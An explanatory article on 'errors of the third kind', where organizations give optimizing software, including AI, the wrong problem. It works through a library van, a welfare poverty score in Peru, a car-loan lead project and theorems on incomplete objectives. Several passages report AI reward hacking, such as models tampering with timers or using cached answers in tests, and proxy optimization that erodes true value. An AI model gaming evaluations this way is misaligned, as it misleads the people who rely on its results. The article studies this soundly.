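# Errors of problem framing when AI systems optimize public and organizational systems

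## What is an error of problem framing?

An error of problem framing, or framing error, means choosing the wrong problem to solve. The fault may lie in the goal, the options people considered, where they drew the system's boundary, or how they measured success. An organization that makes this error can have clean data and correct calculations and still do worse than it could have.

Statisticians wrote about errors of problem framing in the 1950s under the name "error of the third kind", or type III error, and management scientists took up the idea in the 1970s. It matters for AI because hospitals, transport departments, employers and welfare agencies now hand part of their decision-making to software that looks for the best answer to the problem its owners have written down. A conventional routing program works only from that written problem, so it can't notice that a target is foolish, as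 a clerk might.

### The right answer to the wrong problem

*Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) describes four consulting jobs that went wrong. In the simplest, an engineer studying corrosion wanted to know how the sizes of some particles were distributed. He brought a statistician a list of nineteen sizes, from 25.6 down to 0.7, and explained that his method could not detect anything smaller. He asked how to estimate the average and spread of a bell curve whose lower end was missing. The statistician was busy, so he gave the engineer a reprint about the standard technique for this problem, and both men were satisfied.

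But the engineer had in effect picked the nineteen diameters on his list by choosing when to take readings, so they were not a sample of particles. He had stirred his material into a liquid and watched it settle. Large particles sink faster, so the time since stirring corresponds to a particular diameter, and each reading gives the percentage of particles above that diameter. Those percentages were the real data, and the list left them out. He needed a method that fits a curve to percentages. He found this out only because one of his results fell far outside the range of a table in the reprint, and he could find no mistake in his arithmetic.

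Kimball defined the error of the third kind as "the error committed by giving the right answer to the wrong problem". He attributed it to poor communication by both researchers and statisticians. The researcher may think a full explanation would be wasted on a mathematician, or may know just enough statistics to state the question badly, and the statistician may not bother to ask questions.

In another of his cases, the wrong problem came from how the data had been adjusted. A geneticist wanted to compare the mutations that gamma rays and neutrons cause. About 7 per cent of his neutron dose was gamma rays, so he cut the recorded dose by 7 per cent before giving the statistician the figures. The mutation counts still included those caused by the stray gamma rays, so the statistician's test, though correct, made a comparison the geneticist did not want.

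Kimball also saw that people hear only about the errors somebody catches, and he supposed that many more go unnoticed. That applies to any collection of documented cases, so a count of known framing errors is weak evidence of how common they are.

Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, treated the error as a probability, namely how likely it is that people have put their effort into the wrong problem and left the right one unsolved. They represent the same situation in several basic ways and track how the value of a given state changes from one representation to the next. In the same decade, Russell Ackoff, a pioneer of operational research, attacked his own field for its devotion to optimization. The error was also a practical concern for management consultants. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* describes how an industrial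 engineer who looks at a troubled firm sees an inefficient flow of materials, while other specialists see whatever their own training covers.

The probability is hard to use, though, because computing it requires a list of candidate problems that includes the right one, and an organization that has framed its problem badly may well have left that one off. Adams and Hester (2013) place this error in the formulation of a problem, before any analysis starts, and concede in *Accounting for Errors When Using Systems Approaches* that its probability may be difficult to estimate.

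"Type III error" can mean a framing error, which is a fault in the question, but the term also has statistical meanings that take the question as given. In statistics, a type I error is a false alarm and a type II error is a miss, and several people have proposed a third kind. Mosteller (1948), in *A k-Sample Slippage Test for an Extreme Population*, was testing whether one of several populations had shifted above the rest. His third kind of error is to conclude correctly that one has shifted but identify the wrong one. *Controlling Type III Errors*, a teaching note, traces a related usage to Kaiser in 1960, in which the researcher correctly rejects "no difference" but gets the direction of the difference wrong. Heinzl and Waldhoer (2012), in *Relevance of the type III error in epidemiological maps*, use the term in Kaiser's sense and warn that the risk can be large for thinly populated regions.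 Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, follows Kimball's usage but notes that some writers on clinical trials use the term to mean picking the poorer of two treatments.

### The parts of a formulation

Before a machine can work on a problem, somebody has to write a formulation of it. Suppose a town wants software to plan the weekly schedule of its library van. The decision variables are the things the software may choose, which here are the stops and the hours at each.

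The *objective function* is the quantity that the software must maximize or minimize, such as the number of books lent per week. A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, regardless of the effect on the objective, such as a 35-hour limit on the driver's work. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. The town wants residents who cannot get to a library to have something to read, and it counts loans because the van's computer already records them. A *target variable*, or label, is the outcome that a model is trained to predict. If the software forecasts demand at a new stop, its target variable might be the number of loans at each past stop.

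Training a predictive model is itself an optimization. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes machine learning in general as the search for a model that minimizes or maximizes an objective function, relying mainly on feedback on performance, such as prediction error. So the town's system may contain two objective functions, one for forecasting loans accurately and one for turning the forecasts into a timetable. Either can contain a framing error, and accurate forecasts of the wrong target do not correct the timetable.

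### Where a frame can be wrong

Mitroff later wrote a management book on the subject, *Smart Thinking for Crazy Times* (1998). Rebbecca Ganzel's review in *Training* magazine lists the book's five ways of making the error: choosing the wrong stakeholders, considering too few options, phrasing the problem badly, drawing its boundaries too narrowly, and failing to think about the whole system. These overlap a good deal. For systems that optimize, it is easier to ask which of four parts of the formulation is at fault.

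The goal can be wrong. Perhaps the council set out to raise borrowing when the real problem was that some residents could not reach a library. Hand gives a medical case in which data from the same patients can serve two different goals, neither of them correct in general. Among patients who stayed in a trial of two antibiotics for stomach ulcers, 11 of 18 recovered on the first drug and 13 of 15 on the second. This count suits a researcher who wants to know what the drugs do in the body. A doctor deciding what to prescribe also cares about patients who gave up because of side effects. Counting those patients as failures changes the figures to 11 of 29 and 13 of 26. The second drug does better both times, but its lead shrinks from about 26 percentage points to about 12, and with a different pattern of withdrawals the two analyses could have produced opposite rankings.

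The set of options can be too narrow. Software that chooses among van routes will never propose mailing books to homes, even if that would be cheaper and reach more people.

The boundary of the system can leave out something that matters. If the van's extra loans come from people who would otherwise have walked to the main library, the town gains nothing, and a model that covers only the van will not show this. Another example is Piper Alpha, the North Sea oil platform that burned in 1988. *A New Approach to Risk*, a paper on infrastructure failures, recounts that engineers had studied the platform intensively beforehand, as an engineering problem. When the fires began, pressure in the shared pipelines dropped. Crews on connected platforms, who were being pushed to catch up on production, responded by pumping more towards Piper Alpha, which made the disaster worse. The investigation attributed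 80 per cent or more of the causes to human, organizational and institutional failings, which lay outside the problem the engineers had studied.

The error can also lie in the choice of measure. A widely used American health algorithm took patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. A more common example is the misclassification rate, the share of items that a classifier puts in the wrong class. In a 2026 article in Significance, Hand points out that this measure counts every mistake as equally bad. That may be fine for telling a spoken "yes" from a "no", but it makes little sense for fraud or disease, where a miss and a false alarm have quite different consequences.

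*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) further divides wrong measures into three types, using road traffic as an example. A measure can give the right factors the wrong weights, such as too much to journey time and too little to the acceleration that raises emissions. It can use a different quantity to represent the right idea. Or it can cover too small an area, as when a city measures congestion only on its motorways.

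A frame is usually partly right. Teaching slides from the Association for Computing Machinery's simulation group (ACM SIGSIM) distinguish a formulated problem that misses the real one entirely, one that contains part of it and one that contains all of it. The library van is an example of the second kind. Loans are related to access to books, which is why nobody on the council objected to counting them.

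### Framing loss and optimization shortfall

How much does a wrong frame cost? The answer needs two scales. Write U for the true value of a decision, meaning what the organization would care about on full reflection, and V for the objective function it actually posed. Let x* be the best decision available, judged by U. Let x_V be the perfect solution of the posed problem, and x̂ the decision that the system actually produces. Then

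U(x*) − U(x̂) = [U(x*) − U(x_V)] + [U(x_V) − U(x̂)]

The left side is the total value lost. The first bracket is the *framing loss*, which would remain even if the software solved the posed problem perfectly. The second is the *optimization shortfall*, the difference in value between a perfect solution of the posed problem and the one the software found. The identity holds because U(x_V) cancels. It separates two losses that need different repairs.

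Suppose the town has three possible plans, with these invented figures:

| Plan for the van | Books lent per week (V) | Readers reached who have no other library (U) |
|---|---|---|
| Villages and care homes | 300 | 100 |
| Shopping centre | 900 | 20 |
| A mixture of the two | 700 | 60 |

The best plan, the villages, yields 100 readers, and the perfect solution of the posed problem, the shopping centre, yields 20. If the software stops searching early and returns the mixture, which yields 60, the town loses 100 − 60 = 40 readers compared with the best plan. The framing loss is 100 − 20 = 80, and the optimization shortfall is 20 − 60 = −40, which is negative because the mixture yields more readers than the shopping centre.

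The minus sign is correct. The software fell 200 loans short of the optimum, and as a result the van reaches 40 more of the people it is meant to serve. A perfect solver would have doubled the town's loss from 40 readers to 80. A worse optimizer therefore sometimes does less harm, but it can also do more. A program that sent the van to an empty car park would reach nobody, which would add a shortfall of 20 readers to the framing loss of 80.

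The framing loss cannot be negative, because x* is the best of all the options actually open to the organization, including those the formulation leaves out. The framing loss therefore includes any loss from considering too few options. If several plans tie for first place on V, the framing loss depends on which of them is taken as x_V.

Statisticians have long had an informal version of this split. Hand's *Significance* article quotes a remark attributed to George Box, that an analyst makes a "big approximation" in going from the real problem to one that can be solved, and a "small approximation" in solving it. Maier and colleagues analyze the small approximation in detail for machine learning. They divide the gap between a trained model and a perfect one into three errors, which come from the limits of the model family, the data and the search. None of the three can be negative, because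 they are all measured on the posed objective. If they were measured on U instead, any of them could be negative. Maier and colleagues treat a badly specified objective as a separate error that would remain even after perfect training.

Negative shortfalls occur in experiments as well as in hypothetical towns. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* reports experiments that trained agents on nine faulty proxies and scored them on the true reward. In some cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable.

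When the only fault is in the measure, there is also a mathematical limit on the framing loss. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves that the loss from optimizing a proxy is at most the sum of two terms. The first is small as long as there is at least one good option that the proxy does not badly underrate. The second is the largest amount by which the proxy overrates any option. A proxy can therefore be accurate for nearly every option and still be a poor thing to optimize, since one greatly overrated option may be enough to produce a large loss.

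The scheme's weak point is U, because nobody can look it up and people disagree about it. Ganzel's main complaint about Mitroff's book is that Mitroff judges decisions with hindsight and by his own standards. When a charity prepared to grant a dying boy's wish to hunt a bear, Mitroff called it a textbook case of solving the wrong problem and said the charity should have offered the boy a chance to photograph one. But the boy wanted to hunt, and public opinion was divided. The complaint is fair. A claim of framing loss is only as good as the case for the U it assumes, and whoever makes the claim ought to say whose values that U represents.

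### Failures that are not framing errors

A false prediction is a mistake about the facts. If the software expects 50 people at a stop and 10 come, the next month's records will reveal the mistake. Those records may not reveal a framing error, because the loans at the shopping centre can match the forecast. A software fault is a departure from the specification, such as a program that counts the driver's Tuesday hours twice. Testing the program against its specification can find that fault, but it won't find a framing error, because the error is in the specification itself.

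*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems for AI models, uses this ordering. Experts examine a wrong answer by asking a fixed series of questions and stopping at the first "yes". They ask whether the model set up the problem wrongly, for example by ignoring a constraint, before they ask about the formula, units, sign and arithmetic. They therefore label the answer with its most basic error rather than the consequences of that error.

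Some cases fall between framing errors and false predictions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the word "mistakes" for harm that comes from a lack of ability or information. One of its examples is an AI system working on a small piece of a large task without knowing the goals and constraints behind the whole. This is a framing error, though the paper doesn't call it one. The paper's main remedy is to make systems more capable, which suits false predictions better. A more capable planner for the van helps with the framing only if it has been told, or can find out, what the van is for.

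Reward hacking is the related problem most easily confused with framing error. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines it as obtaining a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) collects examples from tests of leading models, including using cached answers and tampering with the timer that measures the result. In the library van's case, the program would be reward hacking if it raised its score by entering each loan twice, which the council would reject as soon as it noticed. Parking the van at the shopping centre is different because the loans are genuine and the program has done what the council asked.

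The two have a common cause. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that hacking happens because capable models optimize proxies, and that it does not depend on particular training choices. Its frequency does seem to vary with the system. *EvalSafetyGap* cites exploit rates of 0.6% for the language model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, though it calls the comparison only suggestive. The flaw in the council's objective, by contrast, would exist whichever program the council bought.

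The border between framing errors and reward hacking is still blurry in places. *EvalSafetyGap* also counts neglect of unmeasured quality as reward hacking, so either term could describe a van plan that lends many books but serves few of the intended readers. In practice, closing the loophole stops reward hacking but leaves a framing error in place. Once the town removes duplicate loans from the count, entering a loan twice no longer raises the total, but the van still parks at the shopping centre.

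## How does a public aim become an objective that a machine can optimize?

In the library van example, a series of small and fairly sensible choices turned a wish to help isolated residents into a weekly count of loans. The van ended up parked at a shopping centre, which no councillor had wanted. Choices like these are hard to avoid. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026), a policy brief from Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, defines AI as the construction of systems that take in data and produce actions to maximize a measurable objective. Public aims are seldom measurable as they stand, so somebody has to translate them into objectives that are.

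### From an aim to a rule

The translation has six steps. For the van, they might go like this:

| Step | The town's choice | Who makes it | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Residents who cannot get to a library should have something to read | Councillors | Nothing yet, though the wording hides disagreement about who counts |
| Decision to support | Where the van stops, and for how long | The head of libraries | Mailing books, and every other service |
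| Quantity that stands for success | Books lent per week | The head of libraries and an analyst | Who borrows, and whether they have another library |
| Dataset | Loan records from the van's computer | Whoever set up the computer | Places the van has never visited |
| Model | A forecast of loans at each possible stop | The analyst | Whatever the records cannot predict |
| Rule for acting | Cancel any stop with a forecast below 40 loans | The head of libraries, or the software's supplier | The difference between 39 loans and 5 |

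No one person makes all six choices. Whoever installed the van's computer may have made the most restrictive one, perhaps ten years earlier and only to track stock. Similarly, health insurers know what each patient cost them but not how much care each patient needed, so they are tempted to use cost as a proxy for need.

Later steps rarely expose a mistake in an earlier one. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of police and court software, which often uses arrests as a measure of crime. Arrest records give a racially biased picture of who commits crime. Developers usually test a model on the same kind of records they trained it on, so a model that accurately reproduces the bias will score well, and the test won't show how far arrests depart from crime.

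The rule that turns a model's output into a decision can matter as much as the model. A threshold of 40 loans, though easy to mistake for a technical setting, amounts to a judgement about whether it is worse to deny the van to a village that needed it or to send it to one that didn't.

A scholarship budget shows how much an aim can change when it is turned into a prediction task. A university might say it wants the best students it can get for its money, and then ask its software to predict how large a discount would sway each applicant. Passi and Barocas quote a calculation from a magazine article. At some universities, a $20,000 scholarship would cover full tuition for one poor student. If the university instead splits that money into four $5,000 discounts for richer applicants who would otherwise go elsewhere, it gains four students who each pay the remaining $15,000 a year, or $240,000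 in total over four years. The poor student then gets no scholarship, even though the software has done its assigned task very well.

Passi and Barocas discuss two explanations of what went wrong. Jack Cook, who wrote about the ethics of data mining, blamed the goal, and pointed out that a university could have asked for the most diverse intake that achieved a given graduation rate. Peter Danielson thought the technology itself was partly responsible, because it encourages people to ask this kind of question. Passi and Barocas find both explanations incomplete, since both skip the stage at which people decide what a "good student" is and what they will give up to get one. Practical manuals offer little help with that stage. CRISP-DM, the most widely used guide to data-mining projects, says to understand the business objective and then convert it into a data-mining problem, but gives very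 little guidance on how to convert it.

### A target that changed twice

Passi and Barocas studied how an aim becomes an objective at a large American e-commerce and media company they call DataVector (all names in the study are pseudonyms). One of them worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017, conducted more than 50 interviews and filled over 400 pages with notes. The project they describe took place at a subsidiary, CarCorp, which collects details of people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

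Nobody had a definition of lead quality. Some staff thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, so they defined quality as whether the person could get finance. But dealers have different approval processes, so one may accept a person another turns away. The first target variable was therefore specific to each dealer, and the task was to match each lead with the dealer most likely to finance that person.

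The data scientists then looked for records of dealers' decisions and found too few. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but dealers had little reason to tell it whom they had approved, and few did. The data scientists advised the business team to start collecting this information. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

They turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. American law doesn't allow CarCorp to obtain a person's exact score without consent, so it had only approximate ranges, from affiliates and lending agencies, for about a tenth of its leads. The new target was the credit score range of the remaining leads.

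The score ranges differed between suppliers, so one might use 476–525 where another used 451–500. A data scientist had begun to reconcile them when the business analysts proposed a shortcut. Market research, and to some extent word of mouth in the trade, suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. So the target changed again, to whether the score was above or below 500.

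Even this didn't work. Many leads fell in the 476–525 range, which straddles the threshold, and the models sorted them only slightly better than chance. Adding free tax statistics by postcode made no difference. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but the data scientist could not tell beforehand whether it would help, and the team decided against it. Two months later the company halted the project.

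Each change had a good reason, but after the first definition, nearly all the reasons were about which data CarCorp had and how tidy they were. The changes also affected how people thought about the project. When a business analyst later explained the failure, he said it was hard to tell one kind of bad credit from another, since there are "a thousand reasons" for having it. This fairly explains why the last model failed. But CarCorp had set out to keep its dealers, and the analyst was now judging the project by a target that had begun as a short cut.

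The choice of target would also have affected the people looking for loans. Under the matching version, nearly every lead would have had some chance of reaching a dealer. Under the 500 threshold, people with lower scores would have reached no dealer, even if some dealers had financed people like them before. It isn't clear which version would have been fairer. A matching model learns from dealers' past decisions and would repeat any prejudice in them, while the threshold might have sent dealers customers they usually ignored. Passi and Barocas leave the question open, and the staff never explicitly discussed it.

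### How data scientists judge a target

CarCorp was one company, and its project never went into use. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, looked for the same kind of reasoning in education and healthcare. In late 2023 they interviewed eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare, for about an hour each. Each participant described a past project and then worked through a hypothetical one, such as predicting which students were "academically at-risk". The interviewer asked which of several outcomes would make the best target, then showed how accurately models could predict each one and asked again.

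"Bricolage" in the title is the French word for making do with what is at hand. It refers to the main finding, that these data scientists started with data already collected for another purpose and tried one target after another until they had something usable. The textbook approach to measurement is to start with a concept, design a way to measure it and then collect data.

They judged a target by five criteria:

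- validity, meaning whether it captures the concept they care about
- predictive performance
- simplicity
- portability, or how easily it transfers to another school or hospital
- the resources it requires

The participants did not apply these criteria with equal strictness. They were often willing to accept lower validity if the target was simpler or cheaper, but several had a fixed minimum for predictive performance. One would go ahead only if a model reached 0.7 on a common measure of how well it ranks cases, on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that participants were stricter about performance because it comes as a single number, while validity takes several kinds of evidence to assess. A team that must reach a fixed level of accuracy but may relax its standard for validity will tend to choose a target that is easy to predict. Guerdan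 and colleagues saw signs of this in several projects.

One response to a failed target was to replace it. A researcher who wanted to predict "health complications" in people with diabetes started with heart disease, but switched to a measure of kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. The model then did better, partly because the blood measurements used as inputs were closely related to the definition of the outcome. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a new method, but said it would have been a more serious concern in a clinic.

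Another response was to combine several variables. One participant, who wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new university students, used admission test scores to predict each student's school grades and took grades below the prediction as a sign of poor work ethic. This had some support, since students who scored low on the measure were more willing to copy homework, and the measure also matched later figures on who stayed and graduated. But an illness or an evening job could also lower a student's grades and make the student more likely to drop out, so the graduation figures don't show which explanation is right.

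Combined measures can also be hard to defend to colleagues. A participant at an education company built a model that estimated student "engagement" from several outcomes, and believed it was more valid than any single one. Engineers and product managers distrusted the model when it contradicted their belief that a new feature had worked. The participant went back to a single outcome that they regarded as "hard data", so people who wanted a good result had a say in how to measure it.

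Other participants borrowed a formulation from earlier work. One, the head of a data science team, built a tool to mark essays from one to six and chose the model that did best on the field's most prominent measure of agreement between markers. That model almost never gave a six, and some students submitted 30, 40 or even 60 attempts trying to get one. Their repeated submissions exposed the framing error, and the team eventually adopted a different measure that left some chance of a six.

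Most errors are less visible. One participant had a model that predicted the results of coeliac disease tests with good accuracy, but then realized that only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results. The clinic wanted to use the model on everyone who came in. The accuracy figures would not have revealed this problem. The team found no way round it and dropped the project.

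Interviews and fieldwork are good evidence of how people choose targets. They can show that a team changed its target because it ran out of data, and what its members believed they were giving up, neither of which can be seen in the finished model. They can't show how often the choice goes wrong. Measuring that would require a large sample of projects, chosen without regard to their outcomes, and an independent check on each target. Guerdan and colleagues instead recruited through their own professional networks, and Passi and Barocas chose the CarCorp project because problem formulation was especially prominent in it, although they saw similar dynamics in other projects. Interviewees can also describe only the mistakes they noticed, a limit Kimball saw in his own cases.

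### How Peru's records came to define poverty

Guerdan and colleagues discuss Mussgnug's argument that data scientists often treat measurement problems as prediction problems. For instance, people who estimate poverty from satellite images tend to say they are "predicting" poverty. They then check how closely the model matches an existing figure, but less often ask whether that figure is a good measure of poverty.

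Peru has run part of its welfare system on an estimate of this kind for about twenty years. Its Household Targeting System (SISFOH, from its Spanish initials) classifies households by poverty level, which helps to decide who can receive social support. Pensión 65, a pension for older people in extreme poverty, is one programme that relies on it. Salud con lupa's *The Path Behind the Invisibles Project*, republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) as *Investigating Missing Pensions*, explains that SISFOH uses a "proxy means test", which Peru adopted in 2004. The test estimates how poor a household is in money terms from indirect signs, such as the type of housing, access to basic services and ownership of certain goods. The usual argument for such tests is that officials can't verify incomes where many people work informally, but surveyors can observe physical signs such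 as a home's roof.

Turning the aim into a score leaves out a good deal. SISFOH scores the household as a unit, so an old woman who lives with relatives may count as not poor because they have an income, even if they give her nothing. Electricity use can count against a household whatever the reason for it. Carolina Trivelli, a former minister who promoted the creation of SISFOH, told the reporters that nobody had designed it to detect individual problems such as abandonment. Other formulations were possible. Jonathan Clausen, a researcher at the Pontifical Catholic University of Peru, has proposed a poverty index for older people that covers seven areas, including health, social connectedness, housing and energy.

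The reporters found that between 2020 and June 2025 Pensión 65 removed more than 81,000 older people and later readmitted them, which they see as clear evidence of wrongful removal. Some people's circumstances may have changed in between, but the figure is large, and many got back in only after a long appeal. The figure is weaker evidence of a framing error. Some removals were mistakes of fact. Peru's Comptroller General documented cases in which officials had removed people on unverified reports that they were dead. The count also includes only people whom the programme eventually accepted, so it may never include those whom the definition itself excludes, such as the neglected woman in a comfortable house.

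*AI public value creation* (Cordella and Gualdi, 2026) uses SISFOH to study how such a system affects the government that runs it. It starts from Mark Moore's model of public management, in which managers balance the value they want to create for the public, their political legitimacy, and what their organization is able to do. Cordella and Gualdi argue that all three have changed in Peru. Legitimacy now rests on the objectivity of a computation. Standard classifications have narrowed public value to what officials can quantify. Staff who might once have adapted to circumstances now carry out fixed procedures. They call the result "algorithmic public value lock-in", in which one of several possible definitions of public value becomes part of the technical infrastructure and is then hard to revise democratically. LSE's summary of the research, *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, makes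 the broader claim that AI can change how governments define social problems as well as how efficiently they deal with them.

The feedback probably arises because officials use SISFOH's classification, which determines who officially counts as poor, to find out whom their programmes have missed. They can see households with old or incorrect entries but not hardship that the form doesn't cover, so they are likely to treat the quality of the records as the problem to solve.

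Recent efforts in Peru fit this account because they focus on better household records, which do not change the definition of poverty. The World Bank (2024) approved a credit of US$55 million to modernize the household registry and make it more inclusive, more dynamic and easier to connect to other systems. A committee of Peru's Congress (2024) called in SISFOH's director that December, and the first question on its list was how often his office updates the register. Pulitzer Center's *MIDIS Creates a Channel To Report Errors That Can Exclude You* (2025) reported that the social development ministry then created a way for any person or institution to report errors or missing information in the classification. These measures may well help, since out-of-date records harm people and the pandemic changed the circumstances of millions of households.

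It is unclear how much of this is due to the algorithm. Cordella and Gualdi say only that the changes "potentially" protect the definition from political negotiation, and a single case can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of having an official definition. SISFOH isn't advanced AI, as the reporters point out, and a paper form with a points table might have become fixed in much the same way over twenty years. In either case, the neglected woman gains little from the new reporting channel, because the form correctly records her relatives' income, house and electricity use, and she has no error to report.

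## Why can better optimization of the wrong objective make results worse?

Every objective leaves something out, and an incomplete one can still do a lot of good at first. The harm usually begins when the system has used up the easy improvements and can raise its score only by taking resources from whatever the objective omits.

### Ten hours and two services

Suppose a council team has ten working hours a day and spends x of them answering the phone and y visiting people at home, so x + y is at most 10. The true value of a day's work is U = ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. Both services therefore matter, and the first hour of each is worth far more than the ninth. Only differences in U are meaningful, so zero is not a special value.

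At first, each service gets two hours, and poor scheduling wastes the other six. The council buys scheduling software and tells it to maximize x, the hours spent on the phone service, because the phone system logs those hours and nobody logs the visits.

| Stage | x | y | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| Wasted hours all in use | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| One hour taken from visits | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
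| Visits almost gone | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |

The software first turns the wasted hours into phone time, so callers get through, visits continue as before, and U rises from 1.39 to 2.77. After that, any extra phone time has to come out of visits. At (8, 2), U gains at a rate of 1/8 per extra phone hour and loses at a rate of 1/2 per lost visiting hour, so shifting time from visits to the phone already lowers U. At (9, 1), the rates are 1/9 and 1. By (9.9, 0.1), the team has six minutes a day for visits and is doing worse than before it bought the software.

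The council would not see the turn in U from its own figures, because x rises throughout. A trial that ended at (8, 2) would have been a success by both U and x, but it would be a mistake to assume that the next hour will do as much good as the last six.

Whether optimizing a faulty objective helps at first depends on which outputs it overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyzes a small exact model with two faulty proxies. The first overrates bad outputs that are initially rare, and as optimization increases, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to about 0.40. The second overrates an output that is already common, and true reward falls from the start, so an organization would probably catch this fault sooner.

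### The theorem and its conditions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of the phone-and-visits story. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared capacity, and each has a minimum value. The robot keeps raising its score on the objective as long as a feasible state with a higher score exists.

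They first prove that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free capacity to raise a mentioned one, as in the move from (8, 2) to (9, 1). The new state would be feasible and score higher, so the process could not have settled.

The result does not yet prove harm, since the unmentioned attributes might not matter much. The second theorem adds a compactness condition, which requires that, for any chosen level of value, however low, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded region. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes true value below the chosen level, provided the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. In the council's case, the floor for visits, y, is zero, and ln y falls without limit as y approaches zero.

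Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two attributes they used as the objective, the system eventually lost value overall. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) recounts an earlier version of this result from economics. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

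In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth says he thinks compactness is the wrong condition. He objects first that it is too weak, because the theorem describes what would happen if the floors were low, and they may not be. If the council guaranteed one hour of visits a day, the software would stop at (9, 1), where U is 2.20, well short of the best possible but still better than the start. A guarantee of about 25 minutes would leave U about where it started. Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can fail under those measures too.

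Neth's replacement condition, "Actual Balance", compares the outcome with the present. It holds if some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Optimizing the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. This condition seems more useful for an organization, because managers can ask whether any improvement in the phone service could make up for home visits falling to the minimum.

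Both versions concern the long run and do not show how soon the decline comes. The meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that published the theorem, also recorded doubts about how well the theorem applies to current systems.

### Where the harm does not follow

If the two services had separate staff and budgets, the software could push x to its limit without affecting y. Protecting the unmentioned attributes has the same effect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot holds all the unmentioned attributes constant, and the objective values the mentioned ones correctly, every gain in the objective is a gain in true value. The council's software would then stop at (8, 2). However, it is difficult to protect attributes that nobody has thought to list.

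Competition for resources doesn't guarantee harm either. In one of Neth's examples, two attributes, x and y, share a budget of 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Moving a unit from x to y always raises true value by 1, so spending the whole budget on y maximizes both the proxy and true value.

The council could also change the objective along the way. At (8, 2), extra time on visits is worth four times as much as extra time on the phone, so the council could tell the software to raise y instead, then step in again at (5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated updates of this kind bring steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to keep up. Without the first assumption, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off at once, because it might destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another. Neth replies that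 choosing each new objective requires knowing how much every attribute contributes to true value, and anyone who knew that would have little need for a proxy.

Stopping early requires less knowledge, because somebody has to be able to tell whether things are getting better or worse overall, but not why. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this approach. It proves that for certain ways of selecting a model's outputs, if the true reward is bounded, it has at most one turning point as optimization gets stronger. Under those conditions, once the true reward has risen and started to fall, further optimization will not raise it again.

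### Mentioning everything is not enough

The council could try to repair the objective by adding visits, but it would then have to say how much a visit is worth compared with a call. Suppose it tells the software to maximize 9 ln x + ln y. The software will choose 9 hours of calls and 1 hour of visits, where U is 2.20. If the weight on calls is 99 instead of 9, the software will choose (9.9, 0.1), which again leaves six minutes for visits.

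In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about such wrong rates of exchange. They assume that the feasible states are bounded and that the objective rises with every attribute people care about. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. Some objective of this kind will drive true value down to a given level if and only if at least one efficient state is that bad. In their restaurant example, the software can sacrifice customer satisfaction completely even though it has accurate data on both satisfaction and meals served.

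In a starker example from the same paper, two trains approach a junction where software can leave the switches in four settings. Its objective scores three of them exactly as people would but gives the fourth, which causes a crash, the highest score, so a thorough search ends in a crash. Cross and colleagues note that they prove only that such objectives exist, not that anyone is likely to write one.

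In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a safe objective would need. They consider an agent that knows its environment well, fully optimizes a fixed objective, and is judged only on outcomes. Any particular good outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the objective must also rank the fallback outcomes correctly. For an agent that maintains a power grid's software, they suggest there might be millions or billions of fallback outcomes, each needing terabytes to describe.

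The theorem relies on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is still very large. The result concerns extremely capable agents with a vast range of possible outcomes, so it barely applies to a program that schedules ten hours a day.

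### Goodhart's law and the top score

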